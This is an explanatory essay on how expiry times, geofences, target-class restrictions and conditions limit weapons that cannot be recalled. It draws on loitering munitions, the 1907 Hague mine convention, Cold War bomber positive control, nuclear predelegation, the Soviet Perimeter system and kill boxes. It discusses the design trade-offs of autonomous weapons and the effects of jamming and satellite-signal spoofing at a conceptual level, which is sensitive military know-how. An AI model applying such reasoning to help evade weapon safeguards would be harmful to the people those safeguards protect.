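# Limits built into delegated authority to use force when no recall signal can arrive: expiry times, geofences and conditions

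## What is delegated engagement authority, and when can it not be recalled?

Delegated engagement authority is permission, given in advance, to attack targets without asking again. Commanders have long given it to subordinates they could not reach during battle. They have also given it to devices such as landmines, which explode when anything steps on them, without a further order. Drones and missiles that search for their own targets have widened the practice, because many fly where no message can reach them. Before launch, someone has to decide what such a weapon may attack, where, and for how long.

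A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. In a hypothetical case, a commander launches one at noon into a sector where enemy jammers block all radio traffic. It can fly for four hours, and the commander has authorised it to attack any armoured vehicle inside a square ten kilometres on a side. At 1:00 the commander learns that a ceasefire has begun and sends an order to abort, but the jammers block it. At 1:40 the munition finds a tank, whose crew think the fighting is over, and destroys it.

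The abort order in this story is a recall signal, or countermand, which is a message that cancels or changes an order already given. Because it never arrived, the noon order became a stale order, one still in force after the facts or intentions behind it have changed. The attack at twenty to two is a case of lock-in of intent, in which a commander's earlier intention is still carried out because nothing can now change it. The weapon did not malfunction. It hit the kind of object it was built to hit, in the right place and on a valid order, but forty minutes after both sides had stopped wanting that. The enemy could have saved the tank by switching off the jammers, but could not have known that a message was waiting to get through.

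The battlefield can also change while the intentions behind an attack stay the same. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A good enough camera might detect that the formation is gone, but no camera can detect a ceasefire, because a tank looks the same just before and just after it takes effect.

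### Why the recall signal does not arrive

Jamming, which broadcasts noise on the frequencies a receiver uses, works best close to the receiver, so a weapon deep in enemy territory is the hardest to recall. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), adds that terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth can also cut a drone off from its operator. Most of today's drones depend entirely on that link and fall or drift off course when they lose it, which at least ends the attack. A weapon with delegated authority continues the attack, which is why militaries want it and why losing the recall signal matters.

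Some weapons cannot receive a recall signal. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a future air-to-air missile that uses a computer-vision algorithm to find its target in an area without communications, where nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, does not consider this a defect, because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator fired the missile. The same is true of the radar-guided missiles that fighters carry now, which differ only in having a less capable seeker. The comparison holds for a missile that runs out of energy within minutes, because few orders become outdated that fast, but it weakens the longer a weapon can stay in the air. There can also be good reasons to leave out the receiver, since an enemy can try to imitate any signal that a commander could use to stop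 the weapon.

Radio silence and destroyed headquarters are older problems, and they affect people as much as machines. Both occurred in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026) reports that on 1 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given to them in advance. This was partly by design, because Iran had decentralised its command after its twelve-day war with Israel in 2025 so that its forces could survive the loss of their leaders, as TWZ's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) recounts. In *Military briefing* (2026), Robert Tollast of RUSI, a London defence institute, suggested that missile crews might be using field telephones or even messengers, because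 an enemy would intercept radios and mobile phones. An order sent by messenger to cancel an attack could take a long time to arrive.

On the night of 7 April, Washington and Tehran agreed a two-week ceasefire. In a briefing transcribed in CNN's *Pentagon Gives Update on Iran War After Ceasefire Reached* (2026), the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Dan Caine, said more than 2,000 Iranian command and control nodes had been destroyed. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said at the same briefing that Iranian forces "can't really talk and coordinate" and might keep shooting here and there. Hegseth was celebrating a victory and had good reason to exaggerate the damage, but Iran had also warned that word of the agreement would take time to reach its units, according to TWZ. Parul's *US Israel Iran Ceasefire Latest Update* (2026) reported that Iranian state television broadcast the order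 to stop firing nearly two hours after President Trump announced the deal.

*Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (2026), by the Washington think tank JINSA, counts 155 missiles and drones that Iran fired at Israel and the Gulf states on 8 April, after the ceasefire took effect, and 14 drones the next day. By contrast, an American B-52 bomber that had taken off the day before landed back in England with its weapons still under its wings, apparently because someone had reached the crew and cancelled the mission.

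We can't tell from these reports how many of the 155 were launched on stale orders. The fall from 155 to 14 within a day is roughly what we would expect if an order was slow to reach units. But Mroue, Gambrell and colleagues (2026), in *Much remains unclear after U.S., Israel and Iran agree*, reported that the firing stopped for a time and then seemed to restart, with a missile barrage on the United Arab Emirates shortly after an attack on an Iranian oil refinery. That looks more like retaliation. The two sides also disagreed about the terms of their agreement, especially on Lebanon. Probably some units fired because they had not received the order, while others had received it and fired anyway.

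Someone must also know that something has changed before they can send a recall signal. Early in the same war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Even with a perfect radio link, nobody can recall a strike based on such an error until somebody notices the error.

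### Selecting a target and completing an attack

A weapon that flies on without its operator may still be attacking a target the operator chose. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the usual reference point, calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

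By this test the munition over the jammed sector is autonomous, because its commander approved a description ("any armoured vehicle in this square") and never saw the tank. The directive does not cover mines, though few devices operate under delegated authority for longer. Its wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that assigns targets to many weapons at once.

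Terminal autonomy is a narrower kind of delegation, in which onboard guidance completes the last part of an attack without an operator's control. With earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, an operator did most of the piloting and gave up control only for the final dive. The onboard guidance could pursue the selected target even if the link dropped. The Israeli Harpy, by contrast, has been able since the early 1990s to detect and destroy enemy radars that no operator has pointed out to it. Just Security considers the Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition and, based on Ukrainian intelligence reports, puts Russia's V2U drone, in use against Ukraine since 2025, in the same category.

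For stale orders, the main difference between these weapons is the time between a person's last look at the target and the explosion. This may be seconds in a final dive, but it can be hours for a weapon that searches on its own, and a person may never have seen the target.

The boundary between the categories also depends on how much time passes. The U.S. Department of Defense counts a homing missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. This assumes the targets stay roughly where they were. If the tanks have 20 minutes to scatter, as in the swarm example, the same missile may find something that nobody chose.

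### Four kinds of limit

If no message can reach a weapon, the weapon itself must carry the limits that stop it from acting on an outdated order. An expiry time ends the authority to attack, or the weapon's ability to act on it, at a set moment without any signal. A geographic limit confines the weapon to an area. The simplest kind is a geofence, a stored boundary outside which the weapon may not fly or attack. A target-class restriction permits attacks only on objects that the weapon recognises as a listed type. A condition ties the authority to something the weapon can check itself, such as whether a radar is transmitting or whether a go-ahead signal still arrives every few minutes.

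Flight termination is the last resort after these, because the aircraft is normally lost. It means deliberately ending a flight, by command or automatically, to keep an aircraft from leaving a safe area. US policy already calls for engagements to stay within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions.

The commander in the opening case had set two of these limits, the ten-kilometre square and the restriction to armoured vehicles. The square protected the next town, and the restriction protected an ambulance that drove in to collect the wounded once the shooting stopped. Neither limit saved the tank, because it was still an armoured vehicle inside the square.

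An expiry time of one o'clock would have saved it, while two o'clock would have been too late, though still early enough to spare whatever the munition might have found between two and four. If authority lasts for *T* hours and the reason for it disappears after *c* hours, the order is stale for *T* − *c* hours, or not at all if *T* is the smaller number. The commander has to choose *T* at noon without knowing *c*. A shorter *T* is safer but gives the munition less time to find anything, and a long search may have been the reason for sending a loitering weapon.

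Whether a condition would have worked depends on what it tested. If the munition could attack only while it kept receiving a go-ahead signal, the jammers would have blocked that signal from the start, and the tank and every other tank in the sector would have survived, with or without a ceasefire. For a weapon meant to work under jamming, this condition amounts to a decision not to send it. A rule that the munition may attack only vehicles that are firing works better here. It needs no radio, and a ceasefire that holds would mostly prevent attacks, but the munition would also leave parked tanks alone all day.

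Flight termination by command would have failed along with the recall signal, because both need the same link. Automatic termination at the edge of the safe area would not have triggered, because the munition stayed inside that area. Only termination by timer would have helped, and it would have done so by enforcing an expiry time.

### The machine and the person

A perfectly reliable timer controls when a munition stops, but it does not determine what the commander will do. A commander who can set a one-hour limit can also set a four-hour one, or launch a new one-hour munition at one, two and three o'clock under the same order without giving it any more thought. Each munition would stop on schedule, but the attacks would go on all afternoon. Short limits do give people chances to reconsider, and a commander who has heard about the ceasefire will presumably not launch the next munition. Whether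 people use those chances when the news is less clear has to be judged from evidence about commanders and institutions.

Some limits depend on the operator. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack, Just Security reports. To the extent that this requirement is a matter of operating procedure, a commander under pressure can drop it without an engineer modifying the drone.

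Araghchi's interview raises the same difficulty at the level of a government. Asked about an attack on Oman, which had served as an intermediary in nuclear talks, he said that it "was not our choice" and that the armed forces had been told to be careful about their targets, Arab Times reported. This may be true, but it is also a convenient thing to say about an attack on a mediator, and Iran's leaders had themselves chosen a system in which units could fight without them. An expiry time on the units' general instructions might have restrained them. If the leaders wanted the attacks to continue, they could simply have reissued the instructions.

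## How can authority be made to expire or to depend on conditions?

The eighth convention of the 1907 Hague peace conference set an expiry time for unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship's hull touches them and which nobody could recall. It forbids these mines unless they are designed to become harmless within an hour of leaving the minelayer's control (text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian). Contact mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had gone on sinking civilian ships after the fighting ended.

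The hour starts when the crew loses control of the mines, so a crew that stays beside them can keep them live all day. Once it sails away, the mines have an hour left, which is long enough to stop a pursuing warship but too short for them to drift into a distant shipping lane. Under the same article, an anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo when it has missed. A mine has no way to detect that a war has ended, but it can detect a slack mooring cable with a simple mechanical switch.

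The convention sets no deadline for making anchored mines harmless while they stay in place. States must only do their utmost to do so "within a limited time". If they stop watching a minefield, they must announce where it is "as soon as military exigencies permit". States that did not yet own suitable mines promised to convert their stocks as soon as possible, with no fixed date.

The rule has hardly been tested. It took effect on 26 January 1910 for the first states to ratify it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* (1907), but it binds them only in wars where every belligerent is a party to the convention. No war since 1907 has strictly met that condition, according to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty and its later use. The convention also doesn't cover influence mines, which respond to a ship's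 magnetism or noise rather than to contact. Even so, the same study concludes that the convention has influenced customary law on sea mines.

The diplomats also gave the convention an expiry date, but with the opposite default, so that after seven years it continued unless a state withdrew. They promised to reopen the question before then, but the First World War began in 1914 and the next peace conference never met.

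### Ending authority by time

Engineers can use several mechanisms to end a weapon's authority, or its ability to use that authority, and any of them can break. A mechanism fails towards stopping if a fault leaves the weapon harmless, and towards continuing if a fault leaves it live.

The simplest limit is the fuel or battery. A loitering munition comes down when it runs out, without a clock, software or a decision by the commander, and a leak or a weak battery only brings it down sooner. But the designer set its endurance, perhaps years earlier, for reasons unrelated to how long a particular order would stay valid. The commander in the opening case needed one hour, but the munition could fly for four. Running out of fuel also ends only the flight, and the warhead may still explode when somebody finds the wreck.

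Self-deactivation applies the same principle to a munition lying on the ground. When the battery that powers its fuze (the device that sets off the explosive) runs down, the munition can no longer fire as designed. Most battery faults make this happen sooner, so they also tend to disable the munition rather than extend its life. The date is approximate because batteries drain at different speeds in heat and cold. The method works only if the fuze needs electricity. Many older mines are set off by mechanical pressure alone, so they can still kill people decades later.

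A timer lets the commander choose when authority expires. It relies on a clock, a power supply and a part that acts at the deadline, and the way engineers connect them determines whether a failure leaves the weapon armed. If the timer has to send a signal to disarm the weapon, a dead clock leaves it live. It is safer for the weapon to stay armed only while a working timer keeps a switch closed, because a dead clock then disarms it, but this design loses some weapons to trivial faults. A computer that reboots in flight and restarts a one-hour countdown also extends the weapon's authority, so the weapon should store the deadline itself. It then needs the correct time, which an enemy may be able to falsify if it comes from satellite navigation.

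Self-destruction adds a detonator to the timer. A fault in the clock, power supply or detonator can leave a live munition on the ground. When the mechanism works, no live munition remains, though the explosion can injure anyone nearby. Self-neutralisation avoids the explosion, for example by flooding a sea mine so that it sinks, or by blocking the path between the detonator and the main charge. A fault in this mechanism can also leave the munition live, and on land, a person who finds the munition can't tell whether the mechanism worked. Designers of non-persistent mines combine self-destruction with self-deactivation, so that a mine whose timer fails still stops working when its battery runs out. Field measurements are needed to show how often this happens.

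All these mechanisms end authority on schedule, whatever has happened in the meantime. A permission that lapses unless someone renews it can respond to a change of mind. The operator's station sends a signal every few minutes, and each signal resets a countdown inside the weapon. If the signals stop and the countdown reaches zero, the authority ends. The dead man's handle on a train works similarly, applying the brakes if the driver lets go. The Hague rule also works this way, but it depends on the minelayer's control instead of a signal.

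With a ten-minute countdown, a stale order can survive for at most ten minutes after the last renewal. A broken transmitter, a broken receiver, a jammer or a dead operator would each stop renewals from arriving, so the authority would expire. The main exception is a renewal that the operator did not intend. An enemy who wants the attack to continue, perhaps against someone else, could record a signal and replay it, so each renewal needs a code that works only once. The operator's own side can also defeat the mechanism by writing a program that sends renewals automatically, whether or not anyone still wants the attack. Ordinary drones use a related countdown to detect a lost link, though it usually triggers a flight home.

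### Bombers that needed an order to go on

In the late 1950s the US Air Force expected that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy its bombers on their runways within minutes of a warning, and that some warnings would be false. It wanted to get the bombers into the air without committing them to an attack. *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, sent to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS) in 1958 and published by the Office of the Historian, describes the solution. Before takeoff, officers would instruct crews to turn back at a given point on their route unless they received a "go" word. In tests over the previous months, the word had reached 95% of the aircraft.

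President Eisenhower approved the system that year under the name "Positive Control", according to *Launch on Warning*, Burr's (2001) collection of declassified documents. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reported that crews who received an order to proceed still had to check it with their base and go through several further cross-checks. The point at which they had to turn round varied with every mission.

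The obvious alternative is to send the bombers all the way and recall them if the alarm proves false. Suppose that 100 bombers are in the air and that any message reaches 95 of them. The two rules then give these results:

| Rule | The attack is still wanted | The alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Turn back unless told to go on | 95 attack, 5 turn back | All 100 turn back |
| Go on unless told to turn back | All 100 attack | 95 turn back, 5 attack |

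The same radio fault costs five bombers under one rule and starts a nuclear war under the other.

Let *p* be the chance that a message arrives and *q* the chance that the commander still wants the attack when the weapon reaches the decision point. Let *V* be the loss from missing a wanted attack and *H* the harm from carrying out an unwanted one. A weapon that attacks only on a "go" signal has an expected loss of *q*(1 − *p*)*V*, and one that attacks unless recalled has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*H*. Since (1 − *p*) appears in both, the quality of the radio link affects how much the choice matters but not which rule is better. The "go" rule is better whenever (1 − *q*)*H* is larger than *qV*.

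For nuclear bombers responding to a doubtful warning, *H* is so large that the "go" rule is clearly better. A drone commander in the middle of a long war may be 99% sure that the attack will still be wanted in an hour. The "go" rule is then worth having only if the harm from an unwanted attack is more than 99 times the loss from a missed one, and many commanders will not believe the harm is that great. If jamming is total, *p* is zero, so the "go" rule stops every attack and the recall rule stops none, as in the ceasefire case.

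This calculation assumes that messages are equally likely to arrive in both situations, but in a real nuclear war the attack that made the "go" word necessary would also destroy transmitters. The 95% came from peacetime tests, so the table probably overstates how well the "go" rule works when the attack is wanted. US nuclear commanders still track a similar figure. In a 2020 instruction examined by the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), they define it as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to carry it out. The analysis uses "positive control" to mean the assurance that nuclear weapons can always be used, whereas the 1958 bomber system was given that name because it withheld the attack until an order came.

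The chief of staff also promised too much when he wrote that the bombers could take off "without the slightest risk should the alert prove to be false". Armed bombers can crash, and Soviet officers who saw them coming on radar could not know about the turn-back rule. A force that returns all at once, with tired crews and empty tanks, is unavailable for some hours. But the central claim is correct, since a radio failure could not by itself send a bomber to its target.

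Missiles had no turn-back point, so any condition on their use had to be met before launch. Burr recounts that in 1960, planners at the National Security Council doubted that the United States should ever launch "irrecallable" missiles solely on information from a warning system. They wanted launch to depend on sensors confirming actual nuclear explosions.

### Authority that begins with silence

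A bomber crew under positive control went home if it heard nothing. On 22 May 1957, by contrast, Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they had no time or means to reach him. This authorisation had no effect until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*.

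Eisenhower's instructions predelegating nuclear weapons use took well over a year to settle. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, shows that he repeatedly tightened the wording. Eisenhower thought that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the text. The instructions listed the kinds of attack that could justify a nuclear response, which included a major conventional assault on US forces abroad but not a border skirmish. An earlier draft, summarised in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to the necessary size and number of weapons and the necessary military targets, and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

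The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains the version of the instructions for the head of Strategic Air Command, the US bomber and missile force. It made the authority "effective only until it is possible to communicate with the President" or someone acting for the president, so the authority expired with an event rather than at a set time. The instructions allowed retaliation for an attack on the United States only if the attack had "in fact occurred", as confirmed by procedures the president had approved, and it was impossible to communicate with the Joint Chiefs.

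The Atlantic commander's instructions related the two conditions differently. They required him to identify every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them all. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* reads, "Only when you have established" that communications are impossible "may you assume that an attack has occurred on the United ..." One observation could therefore satisfy both conditions, because if he could reach nobody, he was cut off from the president and could also conclude that the country was under nuclear attack. The government has kept much of the text secret, so there may have been other safeguards. But on the declassified wording, both conditions depended on how thoroughly the commander checked that communication was impossible.

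The same instructions told him to alert his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. This suggests that a bomber sent out under delegated authority would have continued unless it received a recall message, when messages were least likely to get through.

A clause ended commanders' authority in each emergency once the president could be reached, but the standing permission outlasted Eisenhower's presidency. In the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), an adviser reminded President Johnson that he had approved an updated version that March. The updated version covered four situations, and in two of them commanders could use nuclear weapons only against military targets in the air or at sea.

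A British prime minister's advance orders to the country's nuclear missile submarines are meant to expire when that prime minister leaves office. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine, with orders to follow if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. Pashby notes in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* that Andy Burnham, who took over in 2026, was the sixth prime minister in ten years, so these orders have expired often in recent years. The old letter remains valid until the new one reaches the submarine, so a boat on patrol when the government changes presumably carries orders from someone who no longer has the authority to give them.

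The instructions in the letter can reportedly be to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join an allied navy, or to use the captain's own judgement. Deciding whether the government is gone is therefore separate from deciding how to respond. A captain who wrongly concludes that Britain has been destroyed may open the safe and find an order not to fire. Eisenhower's commanders, by contrast, had permission to retaliate as soon as the conditions held, although they could presumably decide against it.

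The conditions for opening the letter have included both an attack and a loss of broadcasts. In 1983 the captain of a British Polaris submarine was to open a preliminary letter if there had evidently been a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval broadcasts from the country had stopped for four hours. That letter set out the conditions for opening the prime minister's letter. The historian Peter Hennessy learned that the final check was to tune in to the BBC's morning radio programme *Today*. The Independent quotes him as writing that the captain would open the orders if the programme stayed off the air for a secret number of days. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) summarises a later account by Hennessy in which this is only one of the very last tests.

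Forces News repeats a report that submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004, when a power cut in London silenced the BBC station for 15 minutes. Such a short silence would be very weak evidence that Britain had been destroyed, and the report is hard to reconcile with a test that takes days. Crews may start some preparations early, or the report may be exaggerated.

### Perimeter and the rejected automatic launch

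The Soviet Union considered letting a machine make this judgment. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation after the leadership had died. Little is publicly known about it. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter from Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, is the fullest account used here. It draws on a few open publications, including works by Valery Yarynich, a veteran of the Soviet rocket forces. Hoffman (2012) recalls in an obituary essay that Yarynich took personal risks to break down the secrecy around such weapons.

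Perimeter's main component is a set of command rockets. They carry radio transmitters and fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and its authorisation codes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews, even if all other communications had failed.

In the original plan for Perimeter, the Soviet leader could switch the system on at the first uncertain signs of an attack. If no stop order arrived within a certain period, the command rockets would take off automatically. This had some appeal for a leader with only minutes to decide, who could activate Perimeter and wait instead of launching everything at once. The leader could cancel if the alarm proved false, and retaliation would still follow if the attack was real and the leader died.

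Soviet planners rejected the automatic version because they could not rule out that the stop order would fail, and by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed it. The plan depended on a recall signal getting through during what might be a nuclear war, so a broken cable could have turned a false alarm into a real attack.

The arrangement that replaced it requires three conditions before a command centre can order a launch without the leader. The equipment must confirm that it has lost communication with the leader. Sensors must detect nuclear explosions on national territory, apparently by measuring seismic shocks and other effects. The leader must also have given permission beforehand, probably early in the crisis. Even then, people in the command centre must give the order.

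HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' site, repeats a more detailed version of the logic. Once someone had turned it on, the system would look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them, it would check its links to the General Staff. If the links worked and some 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut itself down, on the assumption that surviving officials could give their own orders. If the links were dead, it would pass launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, and that officer could still refuse to launch. This account is second-hand and hard to check, but it agrees with the chapter that a human makes the final decision.

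Ordinary Soviet launch orders also depended on a condition. The command system would not transmit them until the early-warning network had produced a "missile attack" signal. This guarded against a mistake and stopped the leader from ordering a first strike alone, but the leader and the defence minister together could order the central command post to generate the signal by hand if they wanted to strike first.

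### What silence can prove

Early on 24 November 1961, a signal board at Strategic Air Command's headquarters near Omaha showed a problem with the radar stations that watched for Soviet missiles. Officers tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado, but those lines were dead too. Either an attack had begun or the equipment had failed, and both seemed unlikely. Intelligence had seen no Soviet preparations, but backup circuits were supposed to prevent all the lines from failing at once. The commander, Thomas Power, ordered the alert bombers to their runways. After about four minutes the lines came back. Fryklund (1962) told the story in the Washington Star, in *4-Minute Nightmare*.

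The supposedly separate lines all ran through one point, where the fault occurred. Later accounts agree that a single failure cut all of them but differ on its cause. Disaster-Wise (2014) attributes the failure to a telephone technician, while The Week's *7 close calls in the nuclear age* attributes it to an overheated motor at a relay station.

A small calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a surprise attack on a given morning is 1 in 100,000, that an attack would certainly cut the lines, and that a line fails by accident on 1 morning in 1,000. If there is only one line and it goes dead, the chance that an attack has begun is

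0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%.

The accident is about a hundred times more likely. Suppose instead that there are three lines that fail independently. All three would fail by accident on only one morning in a billion, so if all are dead, the chance of an attack is about 99.99%. But if the three lines share a relay station that fails on 1 morning in 1,000, the chance of an attack is only about 1%. The officers in Omaha believed their lines were independent. Someone who trusted the wiring diagram and reasoned perfectly could have been almost certain of an attack that was not happening.

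Fryklund wrote that under positive control, even if Power had ordered a takeoff, the bombers would have turned round unless they received a further order, and the country's leaders would have had at least two hours to investigate. His sources were Pentagon officials keen to reassure the public, but the turn-back rule they described matches the 1958 memorandum.

Another remedy is a second way to check that does not depend on the same communication lines. By late 1961 the United States was keeping a bomber in the air near the radar station at Thule, in Greenland, to see whether the station was still there. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence*, direct contact between a bomber and one of the radar sites settled the question that November. Disaster-Wise describes a similar check by short-wave radio. In Fryklund's account, which mentions neither check, the doubt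 ended when the lines came back.

Natural events may also interrupt communications. In May 1967 a solar storm disrupted American radars and radio, and officers had less than 30 minutes to work out whether the Soviet Union was jamming them to hide an attack, according to National Geographic. A storm can affect many systems at once, so adding radio channels protects against it less than the calculation for independent lines suggests.

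Waiting helps distinguish a communications fault from a destroyed capital, because most faults get repaired. A silence of several days on every frequency has far fewer innocent explanations than a silence of 15 minutes. A submarine captain can wait because a hidden submarine will still be there next week, but Power had perhaps 15 minutes before missiles could arrive. Perimeter's designers used seismic sensors to look for evidence of nuclear explosions, which a dead telephone line cannot provide. But sensors and computers also produce false positives. Burr writes that during the Carter presidency, the national security adviser received a call in the night about 2,200 approaching missiles after someone had loaded an exercise tape into a warning computer.

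A small strike drone has few of these remedies. It has one or two radios, a few hours of fuel, and no independent witness. Its receiver may be able to distinguish strong jamming from an empty channel, but neither condition shows whether its headquarters still exists or still wants the attack. Somebody therefore has to decide before launch what the drone will do if it receives no signal.

That decision also affects the enemy's incentives. If the drone stops when it receives no signal, the enemy can and will protect its tanks by jamming the "go" signal. If the drone continues, jamming can block only the recall, so the enemy would have a reason to leave that frequency open if it knew which one it was. The danger is greatest when silence authorizes an attack, because a jammer, a power cut or a solar storm can then meet one of the conditions for an attack that nobody ordered.

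## How do geofences, kill boxes and target-class restrictions work?

Limits on location and target type depend on measurements of where the weapon is and what its sensors have detected, and either measurement can be wrong.

### Geofences and position error

A geofence checks the weapon's estimate of its own position against a boundary stored before launch. If the estimate is wrong, the check gives a wrong answer, usually with no sign of failure. In the opening case, the ten-kilometre square protected the next town. If the munition is one kilometre east of where its computer places it, it can attack a vehicle almost a kilometre inside the town and still pass the check.

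The usual remedy is a safety margin. If the estimated position can be wrong by up to 1 km in any direction, the weapon may attack only where that estimate is at least 1 km inside every edge. This leaves a square 8 km on a side, or 64 of the original 100 square kilometres. In general, a square of side *L* with a possible error *e* keeps (*L* − 2*e*)²/*L*² of its area, so the same error removes a larger share of a smaller square. With a 1 km error, a square 4 km on a side keeps only a quarter of its area.

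Engineers often state accuracy as circular error probable. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines this for bombs as the radius within which half of them land. If the "possible error of 1 km" is that kind of figure, half of the errors are larger than 1 km. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, the margin would have to be about 2.1 km to cover 95% of them, and only a third of the square would remain usable. The target's position matters too, because a munition just inside the boundary may detect a tank just outside it. Estimating the tank's position adds the sensor's error to the navigation error.

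Satellite navigation is normally accurate to within a few metres, so the margin hardly matters. When jamming blocks the satellite signals, the weapon relies on inertial navigation, which uses sensors and gyroscopes to measure acceleration and changes of direction. The computer adds up the accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get distance, so a small error accumulates twice. If the measured acceleration is off by a constant one millimetre per second squared, the estimated position is off by 180 metres after ten minutes and 720 metres after twenty. On longer flights the error grows in a more complicated way, and cheap instruments drift much faster than expensive ones.

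The following figures assume, purely for illustration, that the possible error grows by 1 km an hour once jamming begins:

| Hours without satellite signals | Possible error | Usable square | Share of the area left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | close to 0 | 10 km a side | 100% |
| 1 | 1 km | 8 km a side | 64% |
| 2 | 2 km | 6 km a side | 36% |
| 3 | 3 km | 4 km a side | 16% |
| 4 | 4 km | 2 km a side | 4% |

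A munition with four hours of fuel, jammed from the start, could attack in about 41% of its square on average. With more fuel, it could attack nowhere after five hours. A margin that widens with the drift therefore also works as an expiry time, though a rather arbitrary one, because it depends on the quality of the gyroscopes. If the designer fixes the margin at 1 km, the munition stays useful for longer, but after the first hour nobody can be sure that the fence holds.

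Some weapons can correct navigational drift in flight. According to a 2016 U.S. Naval Institute history of the Tomahawk cruise missile, the land-attack version compared the ground below with stored contour maps and, near the target, with a stored picture. Newer drones also navigate by images, but these methods need recognisable ground, so they do not work over open sea.

False satellite signals are more dangerous than jamming because convincing ones can shift the estimated position by several kilometres while the calculated error stays at a few metres. A jammed receiver detects that it has lost the signal, so the software can start widening the margin.

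### Kill boxes

A geofence forbids attacks outside a boundary, while a kill box, as US forces use the term, permits attacks inside one. *Kill Boxes Part I* (2025), on the flight-simulation site FlyAndWire, reproduces the official 2014 definition, which describes a kill box as a "permissive" measure for coordinating fire. Normally, aircrew who want to attack a ground target near friendly forces have to coordinate with the headquarters responsible for the troops, artillery and other aircraft there. For a kill box, officers do this in advance and publish the result.

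Kill boxes come in two types, blue and purple. A blue kill box permits attacks from the air on ground targets without further coordination with the headquarters that established it, according to a 2008 article from ALSA, a centre that writes manuals shared by the US armed services. A purple one also lets artillery fire into the area, and it has a floor as well as a ceiling to keep aircraft away from the shells. Each box has a number, the name of the headquarters, the altitudes it covers and the date and time when it is in force, according to a companion article by FlyAndWire (2025), so the permission has a built-in expiry time. The permission removes only the need for further coordination, and aircrew must still identify their target and follow the rules of engagement.

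*Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the first grids of kill boxes to planners in South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s. In the 1991 Gulf War, US planners laid a grid over Kuwait and southern Iraq, with boxes about 30 miles on a side, and sent aircraft to a box instead of to a particular tank. F-16 pilots nicknamed "killer scouts" returned to the same boxes day after day, learned what was in them and pointed out targets to other aircraft. These pilots had wide freedom to choose what to attack, but they looked at the target shortly beforehand and could usually receive a change of orders by radio. When a weapon searches the same box without contact, no person looks at the target shortly before the attack, and no change of orders can reach the weapon.

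Troops who don't know where a kill box is may drive into it, so Fillman and DeFore recommend that every box appear in the airspace control order, which tells all units which airspace is in use and for what. They write that staffs may have updated this order up to 12 times a day in the opening phase of past large operations. At that pace, a weapon that loiters for nine hours without a radio link would miss at least four updates. If friendly troops advance faster than expected and headquarters closes the box, the weapon will keep attacking after the pilots overhead have stopped.

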